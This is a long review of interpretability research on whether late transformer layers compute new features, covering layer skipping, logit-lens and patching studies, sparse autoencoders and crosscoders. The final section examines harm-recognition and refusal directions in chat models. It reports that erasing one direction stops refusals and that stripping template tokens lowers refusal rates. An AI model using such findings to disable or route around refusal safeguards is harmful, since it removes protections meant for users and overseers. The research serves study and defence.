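In a four-layer model with importances 3, 3, 1 and 1, the score is 2.0. If a harder problem doubled the importance of the last two layers, the score would rise to 2.3. If it doubled the importance of all four, the score would stay at 2.0.

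They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of factual steps, or hops. With 20 examples for each level or hop count, the score did not rise with difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B or three Qwen 3 models. A version of the score based on changes in the later predictions gave the same result.

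The depth score counts only a layer's effects on later positions, so it could miss composition where it would matter most. If a model combined several facts at the last token of the question and chose its answer there, the late layers involved might affect later positions only through the chosen token, which the experiment holds fixed. The measurement also starts after the model has seen part of the answer, and the rest of a name is usually easier to predict than its beginning.

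Csordás and colleagues also tested how deep into the model each token of a problem still affects the answer. They replaced the model's state at one layer and position with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. If a model works through the operations in an arithmetic problem in order, erasing the later numbers in deeper layers should still change the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the stack, and none mattered much afterwards. This is good evidence that the model does not fetch the numbers one by one. It could still copy them all to the answer position by mid-depth and combine them there in later layers, since erasing the originals would then have no effect. The weak dependence among late layers in the skipping experiments makes such a long calculation unlikely, at least in the 70B model.

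Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the comparison in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They tested Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on three tasks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model seems to switch from computing to refining, and used three methods to find it. The table gives that layer, counting from 0, for the instruction-tuned models, with the tasks in the same order.

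| Model | Layers | Cosine between write and stream turns positive | KL divergence from final prediction falls below half its maximum | Overlap with final top five tokens exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |

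None of the measures increases consistently from the easiest task to the hardest. Effective depth grows with the number of layers but remains a fairly stable fraction of it, so Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more layers that do not compose features. They also found no increase in effective depth in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and suggest that those models improve by reasoning over more text rather than computing more per token.

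The measures disagree too much to support a single switch. In the 32B model, the switch comes at about two-thirds of the depth by the cosine measure, but only a few layers from the end by the logit lens. The lens results can also be erratic. For a 1.5B reasoning model, the layer where the divergence halves was 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable.

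### One-word answers

The tasks in these studies differ in more than difficulty, and the answers are often long. A worked solution to a contest problem contains many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a formula the model is copying. If 5 tokens out of 100 needed ten more layers than usual, the average over all 100 would rise by only half a layer. Writing out the steps also lets the model read its earlier results from the text, so a harder problem may lead to a longer solution without using more layers per token.

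Averaging is a plausible explanation for Hu and colleagues' results, but a less plausible one for the depth score, because Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect rather than the average. A maximum can also hide a difference between easy and hard problems, though. If the solution to an easy problem contains even one token that uses the full depth, the solution to a hard problem cannot score higher.

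Curth and colleagues avoided these problems with the family stories described earlier, which end just before a one-word answer. They generated 100 stories of each length, from 2 to 10 relations, without irrelevant details, so the stories differed mainly in how many relations the model had to combine. In four of the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), both the probability of family words and the accuracy of the logit lens's top token began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, they began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. The smaller models also answered poorly, so there may have been little successful reasoning to measure.

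An earlier rise in the probability of family words only indicates that the model has identified what kind of word should come next. The rise in accuracy is more relevant to composition, but a logit lens cannot show whether the model solved the longer stories in later layers or only converted the solution into words there.

To follow the information itself, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, for example from "brother" to "uncle". They then patched one state at a time from the original run into the changed one and scored the result by

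recovery = (D(patched) − D(changed)) / (D(original) − D(changed))

where D is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, and negative scores count as zero. If D is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5. Patching the altered word works in the lowest layers and stops working once later tokens have taken up the information. Patching the last token works only after the information has arrived there. The layers in between are the ones in which it is on its way.

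In longer stories, information generally left the altered word at an earlier layer. In stories made up only of brothers and sisters, it also reached the last token earlier on average, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues conclude that pretrained models use more layers to gather information when the chain is longer. The clearest change is that the gathering starts earlier, so some of the extra layers seem to be near the bottom of the stack. The models therefore adapt their use of depth to the problem, but this is not evidence that late layers perform new computation.

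Harder problems made clearer use of later layers after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to the model, in this case only to its attention components. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The models learned the task with both methods, and for longer chains they started mixing information in earlier layers and finished in later ones. After full fine-tuning, the logit lens also gave correct answers at later layers for longer stories, especially in larger models.

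Full fine-tuning raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text from 14.2 to over 1,000, so the model could no longer predict ordinary language, whereas LoRA raised it only to 14.5. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training, while the LoRA models still did well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth for ten relations has no layers left to handle more. They also suspect that a general language model cannot use many of its layers for reasoning because it needs some for other work, such as assembling words from tokens.

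They then applied the older measures, the size of each write and its cosine with the stream, to the same stories. The results for pretrained models were mixed even when they looked only at the last token, so averaging over tokens cannot be the only reason earlier studies found no effect. The older measures miss differences that the logit lens and patching detect on the same stories.

Evidence from outside language models agrees with the results on the family stories. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examined models that classify rows of a table and found that predictions settled later, on average, for harder tasks. However, it defined difficulty by the model's own final accuracy. When a model gives its top answers similar probabilities, a small adjustment more easily changes which one leads, so late changes on hard tasks need not involve additional reasoning.

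### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

Depth does seem to help. Csordás and colleagues ran a regression across 132 openly available base models and found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after controlling for width.

To find out whether the extra layers compute anything new, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's, and measured

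relative error = length of (h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))) / length of h(14B)

Layers at the same fraction of the depth predicted each other best. For example, layer 14 of the shallower model corresponds to about layer 24 of the deeper one. Csordás and colleagues infer that the deeper model is more likely to be a stretched-out version of the shallower one than to perform entirely new computations.

The diagonal is evidence against one simple form of composition, in which the larger model repeats the smaller one's 28 layers and then adds 20 layers of more abstract features. If it did, layer 14 would match layer 14, and the small model would predict the large model's top layers badly. But the diagonal shows only that the two models do similar things in a similar order, and some of that similarity is expected because both start from the same tokens and end with predictions about the same text. *Layers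 at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found a comparable diagonal in every pairing of 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, by checking which texts produce the most similar activations at each layer.

Any new computation in the larger model would be in the part of its state that the map fails to predict. That part can be small and still matter. For example, the larger model might compute the exclusive-or of two properties that the smaller model represents only separately. A linear map can't compute the exclusive-or from those properties, but its error might barely rise and the diagonal would look the same. To test for new computation, one could subtract the map's prediction from the larger model's state, train probes for specific properties on what remains, and check whether the model uses them. The larger model is also wider, so any feature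 found this way might come from width rather than depth. The experiment took 80 days of GPU time, and Csordás and colleagues ran it only on this pair of models. They say that others should repeat it on deeper ones.

### Loss falls in inverse proportion to depth

Liu and colleagues approached the same question through the amount by which extra layers improve predictions. They fitted the losses of about 200 training runs with a sum of separate terms for width, depth and amount of data. The depth term was

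c / (number of layers)^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3

so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that is due to limited depth.

They compared this exponent with those that different uses of depth would produce. Suppose every layer estimates the same overall change to the state and makes its own independent error. Averaging over L layers makes the typical error fall as 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L. If the layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/L². The L independent errors add up to about √L/L², and squaring this gives a loss that falls as 1/L³. Under composition, the exponent depends on the structure of the data, so there is no single value to test.

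Small networks without attention behaved as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent rose to about 3 with enough training when the 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, but stayed near 1 when each layer had its own random weights. They conclude that most layers of a language model probably reduce error by averaging.

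The exponent is evidence against fully trained smooth steps, but it cannot rule out composition, which does not predict a particular value. To do that, Liu and colleagues rely on how the states change. Under composition, the states of simple inputs should stop changing early. In Pythia-410M, the states of 99.6% of tokens kept turning by similar small angles throughout the middle layers. The other 0.4% did stop early, but those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents rather than easy tokens. However, an angle does not show what a layer wrote. After settling on a prediction for an easy token, a model may go on adjusting its confidence or storing context for later positions, while the same layers compute something new for a harder token.

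Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and the layers within a group do similar work. In Pythia-12B, they gave the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name of the building, and restored one state at a time from the normal run. Restoring states in two groups of layers helped recover "Seattle". The earlier group seems to retrieve what the model knows about the building, and the later group to extract the city. If deeper models mostly have larger groups, the extra layers would lower the loss by averaging, and layers at the same relative depth would match across models, as they do in Qwen. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence on deeper models. Late layers could still build on early ones, but there is little reason to expect that adding layers creates new kinds of features.

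### Architecture or training

A standard transformer has separate weights in every layer, so a skill learned in layer 10 is not available in layer 40 unless the model learns it again there. Universal transformers avoid this by reusing the same weights at successive depths. Csordás and colleagues compared a 244-million-parameter standard transformer with MoEUT, a universal transformer of the same size, on arithmetic problems. Language models normally learn to predict every token, including the unpredictable numbers in a question, but some of the models in this experiment learned to predict only the answers.

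The standard model trained to predict both questions and answers hardly used its second half, much like a large language model. When it did not have to predict the questions, it used more of its layers. MoEUT used more layers under either objective. The table gives accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
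|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Under the ordinary objective, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model but solved fewer of these problems. It solved more only when the training objective excluded the questions. So neither the architecture nor the objective explains the result by itself, and using more layers does not guarantee better answers. The evidence on depth comes from four problems that Csordás and colleagues inspected by hand, so the differences in depth are less certain than the accuracies.

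All the models they trained from scratch, including the standard ones, used more depth for later steps of a calculation. But fine-tuning every weight of the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on similar arithmetic mainly changed how the model processed the last one or two tokens before the answer, even when they trained it only on answers. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of full fine-tuning on the family stories. Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain both the difference and why their models lost the ability to predict ordinary text.

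In *LEV* (2026), a model that repeatedly passes its state through the same layers gained more from extra passes on harder questions. Going from one pass to four brought a net gain of 10 correct answers on 72 standard questions and 19 on 111 hard ones. The model gained almost nothing on easy questions, but it had little room to improve because it already solved nearly all of them with one pass. A more informative result is that the extra passes added 19 points on language understanding and none on two tests of taste, as we would expect if they help to combine facts.

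Training can also change how a model uses its depth, even if the final architecture stays the same. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training until it reached full depth. They compared it with a 1.7-billion-parameter model of the same design that had all its layers from the start. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores and solved 16–19% of math word problems, versus 14% for the ordinary model, although their loss on general text was almost the same. The standard architecture therefore does not by itself force a model to underuse its late layers.

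Kapl and colleagues also tested LN-Scaling, a method that shrinks the normalised input to deeper layers and is meant to make those layers more useful. It lowered the depth score and reduced accuracy on math word problems to 11%. Yet on simple artificial reasoning tasks, the model trained with LN-Scaling scored 44%, compared with 35% for the ordinary model and 41% and 47% for the two grown models. A model can therefore have a lower depth score and still reason better on some tasks, so the score is a poor substitute for testing what the late layers compute.

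## Do new features appear in late layers when activations are decomposed?

Linear probes can test whether a late layer makes a property readable, but only for properties that researchers thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels because they learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. If the composition account is right, the dictionary learned from a late layer should contain features that have no counterpart in the layer below.

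### Training a dictionary for one layer

An SAE is a network with a single hidden layer. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished language model, often the residual stream at one layer. For each state h, it computes

f = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The list f has one number for each dictionary entry and is much longer than h. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the others give the strength of the active entries. To rebuild the state, the second line multiplies each active entry's strength by its decoder vector, a fixed direction in the stream, and adds up the results. In a common version, training minimises

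(length of h − ĥ)² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Other versions limit the number of active entries directly.

The dictionaries used for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 entries per layer for states of 768 numbers. Those for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, from the public Gemma Scope collection, have 16,384 entries for states of 2,304 numbers, and about 60 to 140 entries are active on an average token. Researchers usually call the entries features, but each is only a candidate feature, because the dictionaries are trained to describe the activations compactly, and a compact description may not correctly list the properties the model uses.

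### Two ways to match entries

Each layer's dictionary is trained separately, so entry 500 in one has no connection with entry 500 in the next. Researchers match entries either by comparing their decoder vectors, usually by cosine similarity, or by running the model on a large body of text and checking whether two entries are active on the same tokens. An entry counts as new if no entry in the layer below is similar enough, and as passed through if it has a close match in the layer above.

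Comparing directions by cosine similarity can make an old feature look new. For example, a feature could be active on exactly the same tokens in two adjacent layers, but along directions 80 degrees apart. The cosine would be only 0.17, even though co-activation would match the two perfectly. This is realistic because directions shift with depth, which is partly why the tuned lens needs a separate correction for each layer. Co-activation fails when two different properties nearly always occur together, such as harmfulness and refusal, because it cannot separate them.

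Neither method applies the stricter definition of a new feature, since neither tests linear readability or use by the model.

### Rapid turnover in GPT-2 Small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched dictionary entries between adjacent layers by co-activation. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and correlated the activity of every entry with that of every entry one layer up, counting a correlation of at least 0.95 as a match. Some entries persisted across many layers. An entry for panic, for example, had a close counterpart in each dictionary from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the entries appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

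The 80% figure supports the composition account less strongly than it appears to, because the criterion for a new entry is very strict. Suppose an entry is active on 100 tokens and its counterpart in the next layer is active on 90 of the same tokens, always with equal strength. For entries this rare, the correlation is about 90/√(100 · 90), or 0.949. This is just below the threshold of 0.95, so the first entry would count as having disappeared and the second as new. Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold by judging from descriptions of paired entries whether the two meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and some were wrong. It described one entry as being about cushioning and its counterpart as being about flat surfaces, but both were active on the word "pad" and their correlation was 0.99. Errors like this make equivalent entries look different, which would push the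 threshold up and inflate the number of new entries.

To see how new entries might arise, Balcells and colleagues looked for combinations resembling logic gates. One resembled an AND gate: an entry for Estonia in the layer-2 dictionary was almost never active unless two layer-1 entries were, one for places in the Baltic region and another mainly for place names connected with Estonia. Another resembled an OR gate, with a layer-2 entry for the word "currently" active almost every time either of two lower-layer entries for present states was. The measurements don't fully establish either gate, because the Estonia entry may stay inactive on some tokens where both of its inputs are active, and the "currently" entry may be active on some where neither input is.

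Even a perfect AND or OR would not be a new feature in the strict sense, because a linear probe can already read either from the layer below. An exclusive-or would be new, and if its two inputs are independent and each is present half the time, it has zero correlation with either of them, so it would be among the unmatched entries. Some of the unmatched 80% could be exclusive-ors, but the correlations alone can't distinguish them from entries that merely fell short of 0.95. The gates that Balcells and colleagues list all come from layers 0 to 4, so they are not examples of late composition.

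Other new entries are narrower versions of earlier ones. An entry in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. The model may have combined the word with its legal context, or the layer 4 dictionary may have split a feature that the layer 2 dictionary represents with a single entry.

The correlations have some causal meaning. When Balcells and colleagues deleted dictionary entries one at a time, the effect on entries one layer up was larger, on average, for more strongly correlated pairs. Their comparison leaves out the final layer's contribution, because each dictionary describes the state entering a layer, so the last pair covers what the second-to-last layer adds.

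### Closer matches in Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found the opposite trend in Gemma 2 by matching entries through their weights. They first rescaled the weights by each entry's activation threshold, because states grow longer with depth. They then paired each entry with exactly one entry in the next layer to minimize the total squared distance between the weights, and a language model compared the descriptions of the matched entries. Hardly any pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, but the number increased after layer 10. Entries from layers 10, 12 and 20 kept a similar meaning for about five layers.

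This method cannot measure the rate of new features, because it assigns every entry a partner even if nothing similar exists. The failure in the early layers may also come from the dictionaries, which describe their layers at different levels of detail. On average, 141 entries are active per token in the layer-2 dictionary, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues used dictionaries with more similar numbers of active entries, the matched entries approximated the next layer's state better.

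They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the state with one layer's dictionary, replaced each active entry with its match, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly. But passing on the previous layer's reconstruction worked about as well in the later layers, and better in a separate test on layers 20 and 21. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the matches, and mainly confirms that skipping a single late layer often does little harm.

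Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report rates for both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They counted an entry as unmatched if its decoder vector had a cosine below 0.3 with every decoder vector in the next layer. They also compared adjacent dictionaries as wholes by measuring the overlap between the spaces spanned by their 50 main directions, from 0 for spaces at right angles to 1 for identical spaces.

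| Model | Unmatched, layer 0 to 1 | Unmatched, layer 1 to 2 | Unmatched, later layers | Alignment of main directions, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 86.8% | 16.0% | 30–40% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.8% | 51.9% | under 5% | 0.51 |

By the first measure, Gemma's late layers hardly change their features, while each of GPT-2's replaces about a third of them. By the second, Gemma's late layers change their features more than GPT-2's do. Both measures use the same decoder vectors, so the difference between the models depends heavily on what one compares.

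Gemma has more than twice as many layers as GPT-2, so each one might change less. That explains only part of the gap, since two steps that each lost 5% of the entries would together lose about 10%. Dictionary size may also contribute, because a larger dictionary can divide features more finely, which leaves more entries without an exact counterpart. GPT-2's dictionaries have 32 entries per dimension of the state, compared with 7 for Gemma's.

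Measured turnover depends on the matching criterion, even within one model. Balcells and colleagues used the same GPT-2 dictionaries as Cho and colleagues and found 80% turnover in the later layers, where the cosine measure gives 30–40%. A correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict, while a cosine threshold of 0.3 is lenient because two vectors with that cosine share only 9% of their squared length. Each dictionary entry also has thousands of possible partners, so some unrelated pairs may pass the cosine threshold.

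Cho and colleagues count the features that disappear, meaning lower-layer entries with no match in the upper layer. The number of new features can be very different. If 15,600 of Gemma's 16,384 lower entries had matches, but those matches covered only 8,000 upper entries, under 5% of features would have disappeared while about half of the upper dictionary would be new. The low rate in Gemma therefore fits the refinement account but doesn't rule out new features in late layers.

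The paper's deletion experiments give better evidence of what late features do. They tested single-token features, which are active on one word and its variants. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting such a feature lowered the word's logit by 0.02 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. Deletions in the last quarter disrupted later layers about a seventh as much as deletions in the first. This agrees with the layer-skipping results, in which late layers mostly affected the output directly. Some of the contrast is unavoidable, because an early feature has more layers after it to disrupt. Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder vectors point towards a particular token's embedding, so a direct effect on that token is unsurprising. Features that stand for a single word are also unlikely to show late composition.

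### From structure to meaning to output

Matching rates don't measure what late entries represent. Sun and colleagues examined what dense entries represent in Gemma 2 2B, where dense means active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In the early layers, many track the position in a sentence or paragraph, or whether a word is a noun, verb or other content word. In the middle layers, some seem to follow the current topic. In one text, for example, one entry of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. When steering activated one entry of such a pair, the model's continuation moved towards the topic that entry had followed in the text.

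The number of dense entries is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 but rises in the final two layers, where the space they span also changes markedly. Some of the entries there regulate entropy, and others promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. The last layer's dictionary has 114 of these first-letter entries, 21 of them dense, and they concern the next token, not the current one.

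This shift supports the view that layers work in stages, because the late entries with a known function mostly help produce the output. It is less clear whether "the next token begins with R" is a new feature, since it may follow directly from candidates the model has already identified. In that case, the late layers are re-expressing existing information. These entries are dense only in the final layer, so versions that activate less often may exist in earlier layers. A linear probe for the next token's first letter at each layer would help settle whether the feature is new. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense entries, so the rest might do something else.

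Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, used linear probes to track properties of the input. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the probes read the properties of single objects best at layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects at layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies at layers 10 to 15. One valid analogy was "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", which Bogdan made invalid by swapping the last two nouns.

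That test is close to the exclusive-or, because reversing both pairs keeps the analogy valid and reversing only one breaks it. A linear probe therefore could not read validity from the order of each pair alone. The model apparently computes validity by around the middle of the stack.

In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, relations and analogies each had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The second peak still falls in the first half of the model, so it is not evidence of late composition. The peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, which suggests that the model adds information about these relations twice. The second addition may use information from elsewhere in the text. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the test phrase and probed the last word, information about the phrase was most readable around layer 35.

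A property can also be readable well before its probe accuracy peaks, so the peak doesn't show where the property first appears. Late layers may compute properties that Bogdan did not probe for, so lower accuracy there doesn't mean they create nothing.

The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes representations that a model can put into words. According to the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, these occupy a band of intermediate layers. This fits a model that works with meanings in its middle layers and prepares its output later. But this finding doesn't establish what the last layers hold, since they could compute features that the model uses but cannot report.

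### How a dictionary can invent or miss a new feature

The SAE entries for a feature may differ between two layers even if the model has not changed the feature. Suppose one layer's dictionary has a single entry for "evidence", active on 100 tokens, and the next layer's has separate entries for court evidence and scientific evidence, each active on 50 of those tokens. If all the activations are equally strong, each narrow entry has a correlation of about 0.71 with the broad one. Under the criterion of Balcells and colleagues, this counts as one feature disappearing and two appearing, although both layers may represent all three properties equally well.

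Earlier work cited by Cho and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so a rate of new dictionary entries between layers needs a baseline. Researchers could train two dictionaries on the same layer and measure what fraction of entries fail to match, since the model's computation can't cause those mismatches. Only a higher rate between adjacent layers would be evidence of change.

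The choice of dictionary can reverse a trend over depth. Cho and colleagues counted single-token features in Gemma-2-2B with two sets of dictionaries. The count fell from 156 at layer 1 to 99 at layer 9 with Gemma Scope, but rose from 64 to 318 with a set trained by a different method and with twice as many entries. A researcher using only one set could therefore mistake an effect of the dictionaries for a difference between layers.

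Dictionaries can also miss features. An SAE never rebuilds the state perfectly, and training favours entries that account for a large part of it. If a late layer writes an exclusive-or with length 1 into a stream of length 10, the new feature makes up about 1% of the squared length. A dictionary that leaves 5% unexplained could omit it. Late features are especially easy to miss because most late writes are small compared with the stream.

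Balcells and colleagues tested whether features that disappear are still present in this unexplained part. They took what the next layer's dictionary failed to rebuild and measured how much of it lay along the missing feature's old direction. They found no sign of them there and suggest that the features may have split or merged. This makes it less likely that the dictionary simply left them out, but the test would miss a feature whose direction had changed. The test also covers only features that disappear. Testing a feature that seems new would require looking for its direction in what the lower layer's dictionary failed to rebuild.

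### One dictionary for several layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to avoid matching altogether. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once. It computes one shared list of activations and uses it to rebuild every layer:

f = σ(Σ W_enc(l) · h(l) + b_enc)

ĥ(l) = W_dec(l) · f + b_dec(l)

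Each entry in a crosscoder's dictionary has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer, so it can represent a feature that persists while its direction rotates. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes tracking features across layers as part of the method's original purpose, and adapts it to follow features through training. In principle, a feature that first appears at layer 20 would have decoder vectors close to zero in length before that layer and much longer ones from there onwards. Because all layers share one dictionary, a feature would not be renamed or split between layers, as it could be if each layer's dictionary were trained separately.

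Decoder vectors can be misleading. The ICML paper *fmxcoders* found that decoder lengths in standard crosscoders are spread evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively drive each dictionary entry's activation. An entry could therefore respond to something that exists only at layer 20 and still help to reconstruct layer 5, because that thing tends to occur together with some other property at layer 5. Its decoder lengths would then wrongly suggest that the feature was already present at layer 5. This error biases the evidence towards the refinement account, while splitting and renaming between separate dictionaries bias it towards the composition account.

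Entries that seem confined to late layers would also need checking. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two models and found that the entries exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and mix several meanings. Entries exclusive to certain layers may have the same fault, although this is only an analogy. A crosscoder also leaves part of each state unexplained, so it can miss a small late feature.

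## At what depth do harm recognition and refusal become readable, and do their directions change afterwards?

Comparing dictionaries cannot settle whether late layers add features, partly because nobody knows in advance which features to look for. Researchers can test this directly with a labelled property, such as whether a request is harmful. Harmfulness is a good choice because public datasets mark requests as harmful or harmless, and chat models usually either clearly help or refuse. Recognising harm can also be separated from refusing, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. If late layers only refine existing features, both harm and refusal should be readable by about mid-depth, and after that their directions should stay the same while their strength changes.

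Most work on these directions builds on Arditi and colleagues, who found that erasing a single direction stops chat models from refusing, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. Their method compares candidate directions from different layers, so it also gives a first indication of depth. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* used the same method to select directions in base models and their fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best candidate came from layer 11 of 32 in the base model and both fine-tuned versions. In Gemma-2-9B, it came from layer 23 of 42 before and after fine-tuning.

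A direction that can control refusal evidently exists about a third of the way up one model and slightly past the middle of the other. Refusal may first become readable at different layers, because the selection method picks directions that change the model's behaviour, which favours layers with enough of the network above them for the change to take effect.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

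The depth at which refusal appears depends on where in the prompt it is measured. Zhao and colleagues first noticed this when they removed the template tokens between the user's words and the reply. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, with smaller drops in Llama 2 7B (100% to 85%) and Qwen2 7B (98% to 81%). Part of the processing that leads to refusal therefore seems to happen at the template tokens, although removing them also makes the input unusual, which might weaken refusal by itself.

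They then scored each state h by which of two groups it resembled more:

s(h) = cosine(h, average refused harmful request) − cosine(h, average accepted harmless request)

A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. By this score, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones grouped by harm at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token, as described in the first section. The grouping by harm held across the layers of all three models.

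In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by refusal began in early layers, as the refinement account would predict. In Llama 2, strong refusal signals appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this less capable model needs more layers to determine whether to refuse. Of the three models, Llama 2 is therefore the best candidate for a late refusal feature, unless its earlier layers represent the decision in a way the score doesn't detect.

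The result is weaker for individual requests than for the average over many. To build a detector of harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the score at the last instruction token over all layers and treated any positive result as harmful. On harmful requests that the model had accepted, the detector was right 94% of the time in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2, where guessing would get 50%. On harmless requests that the model had refused, it was right 100%, 79% and 92% of the time, respectively. So this measure often fails to show that Llama 3 or Qwen2 has recognised the harm in a request it accepts. Averaging over layers might hide a signal that is clear at some depths, and some of the accepted requests may have been only mildly harmful.

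### Two directions that both cause refusals

To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhao and colleagues added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the tokens of harmless instructions at a single layer. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals when added at layer 9 (94% of instructions), and the refusal direction when added at layer 11 (100%). In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

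By a third of the way up Llama 3, the residual stream is in a form that the remaining layers can turn into a refusal. Adding a direction at later layers has a weaker effect, but that is little evidence about what those layers do. A change at the instruction tokens can reach the reply only through attention in the layers above, so its effect must disappear as the change is made closer to the top.

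Both directions can cause refusals, so steering alone does not show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues separated them with a reply-inversion task. After a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room", they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task "No", a word typical of refusals, means that the request is harmless.

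On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction in Qwen2 changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The paper reports similar results for the other models.

The harmfulness direction therefore passes the test that a feature must affect the model's behaviour, because it changes the answer to a question about the request, even when that answer is the opposite of a refusal. The refusal direction behaves more like a push towards words of refusal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' description of it as a surface-level signal.

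They also found that harmfulness directions differ more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. A model could represent several kinds of harm separately and refuse when at least one is present. As with the simpler logical combinations in the first section, a linear probe can read "at least one" from the sum of the separate features. A general refusal signal could therefore combine earlier harm features without being a new feature in the strict sense.

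### The directions separate in late layers

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the cosine between the harm-recognition and refusal directions at all 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the directions from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless UltraChat requests, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. The cosine peaked around layer 12, then dropped through layers 20 to 28.

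The cosine between the harm-recognition and refusal directions changes after mid-depth, which contradicts the simplest version of the refinement account. Changing only the strength of the directions would leave the cosine the same, so at least one of them must rotate. But the rotation could come from either a new feature or the translation of an existing one into output tokens.

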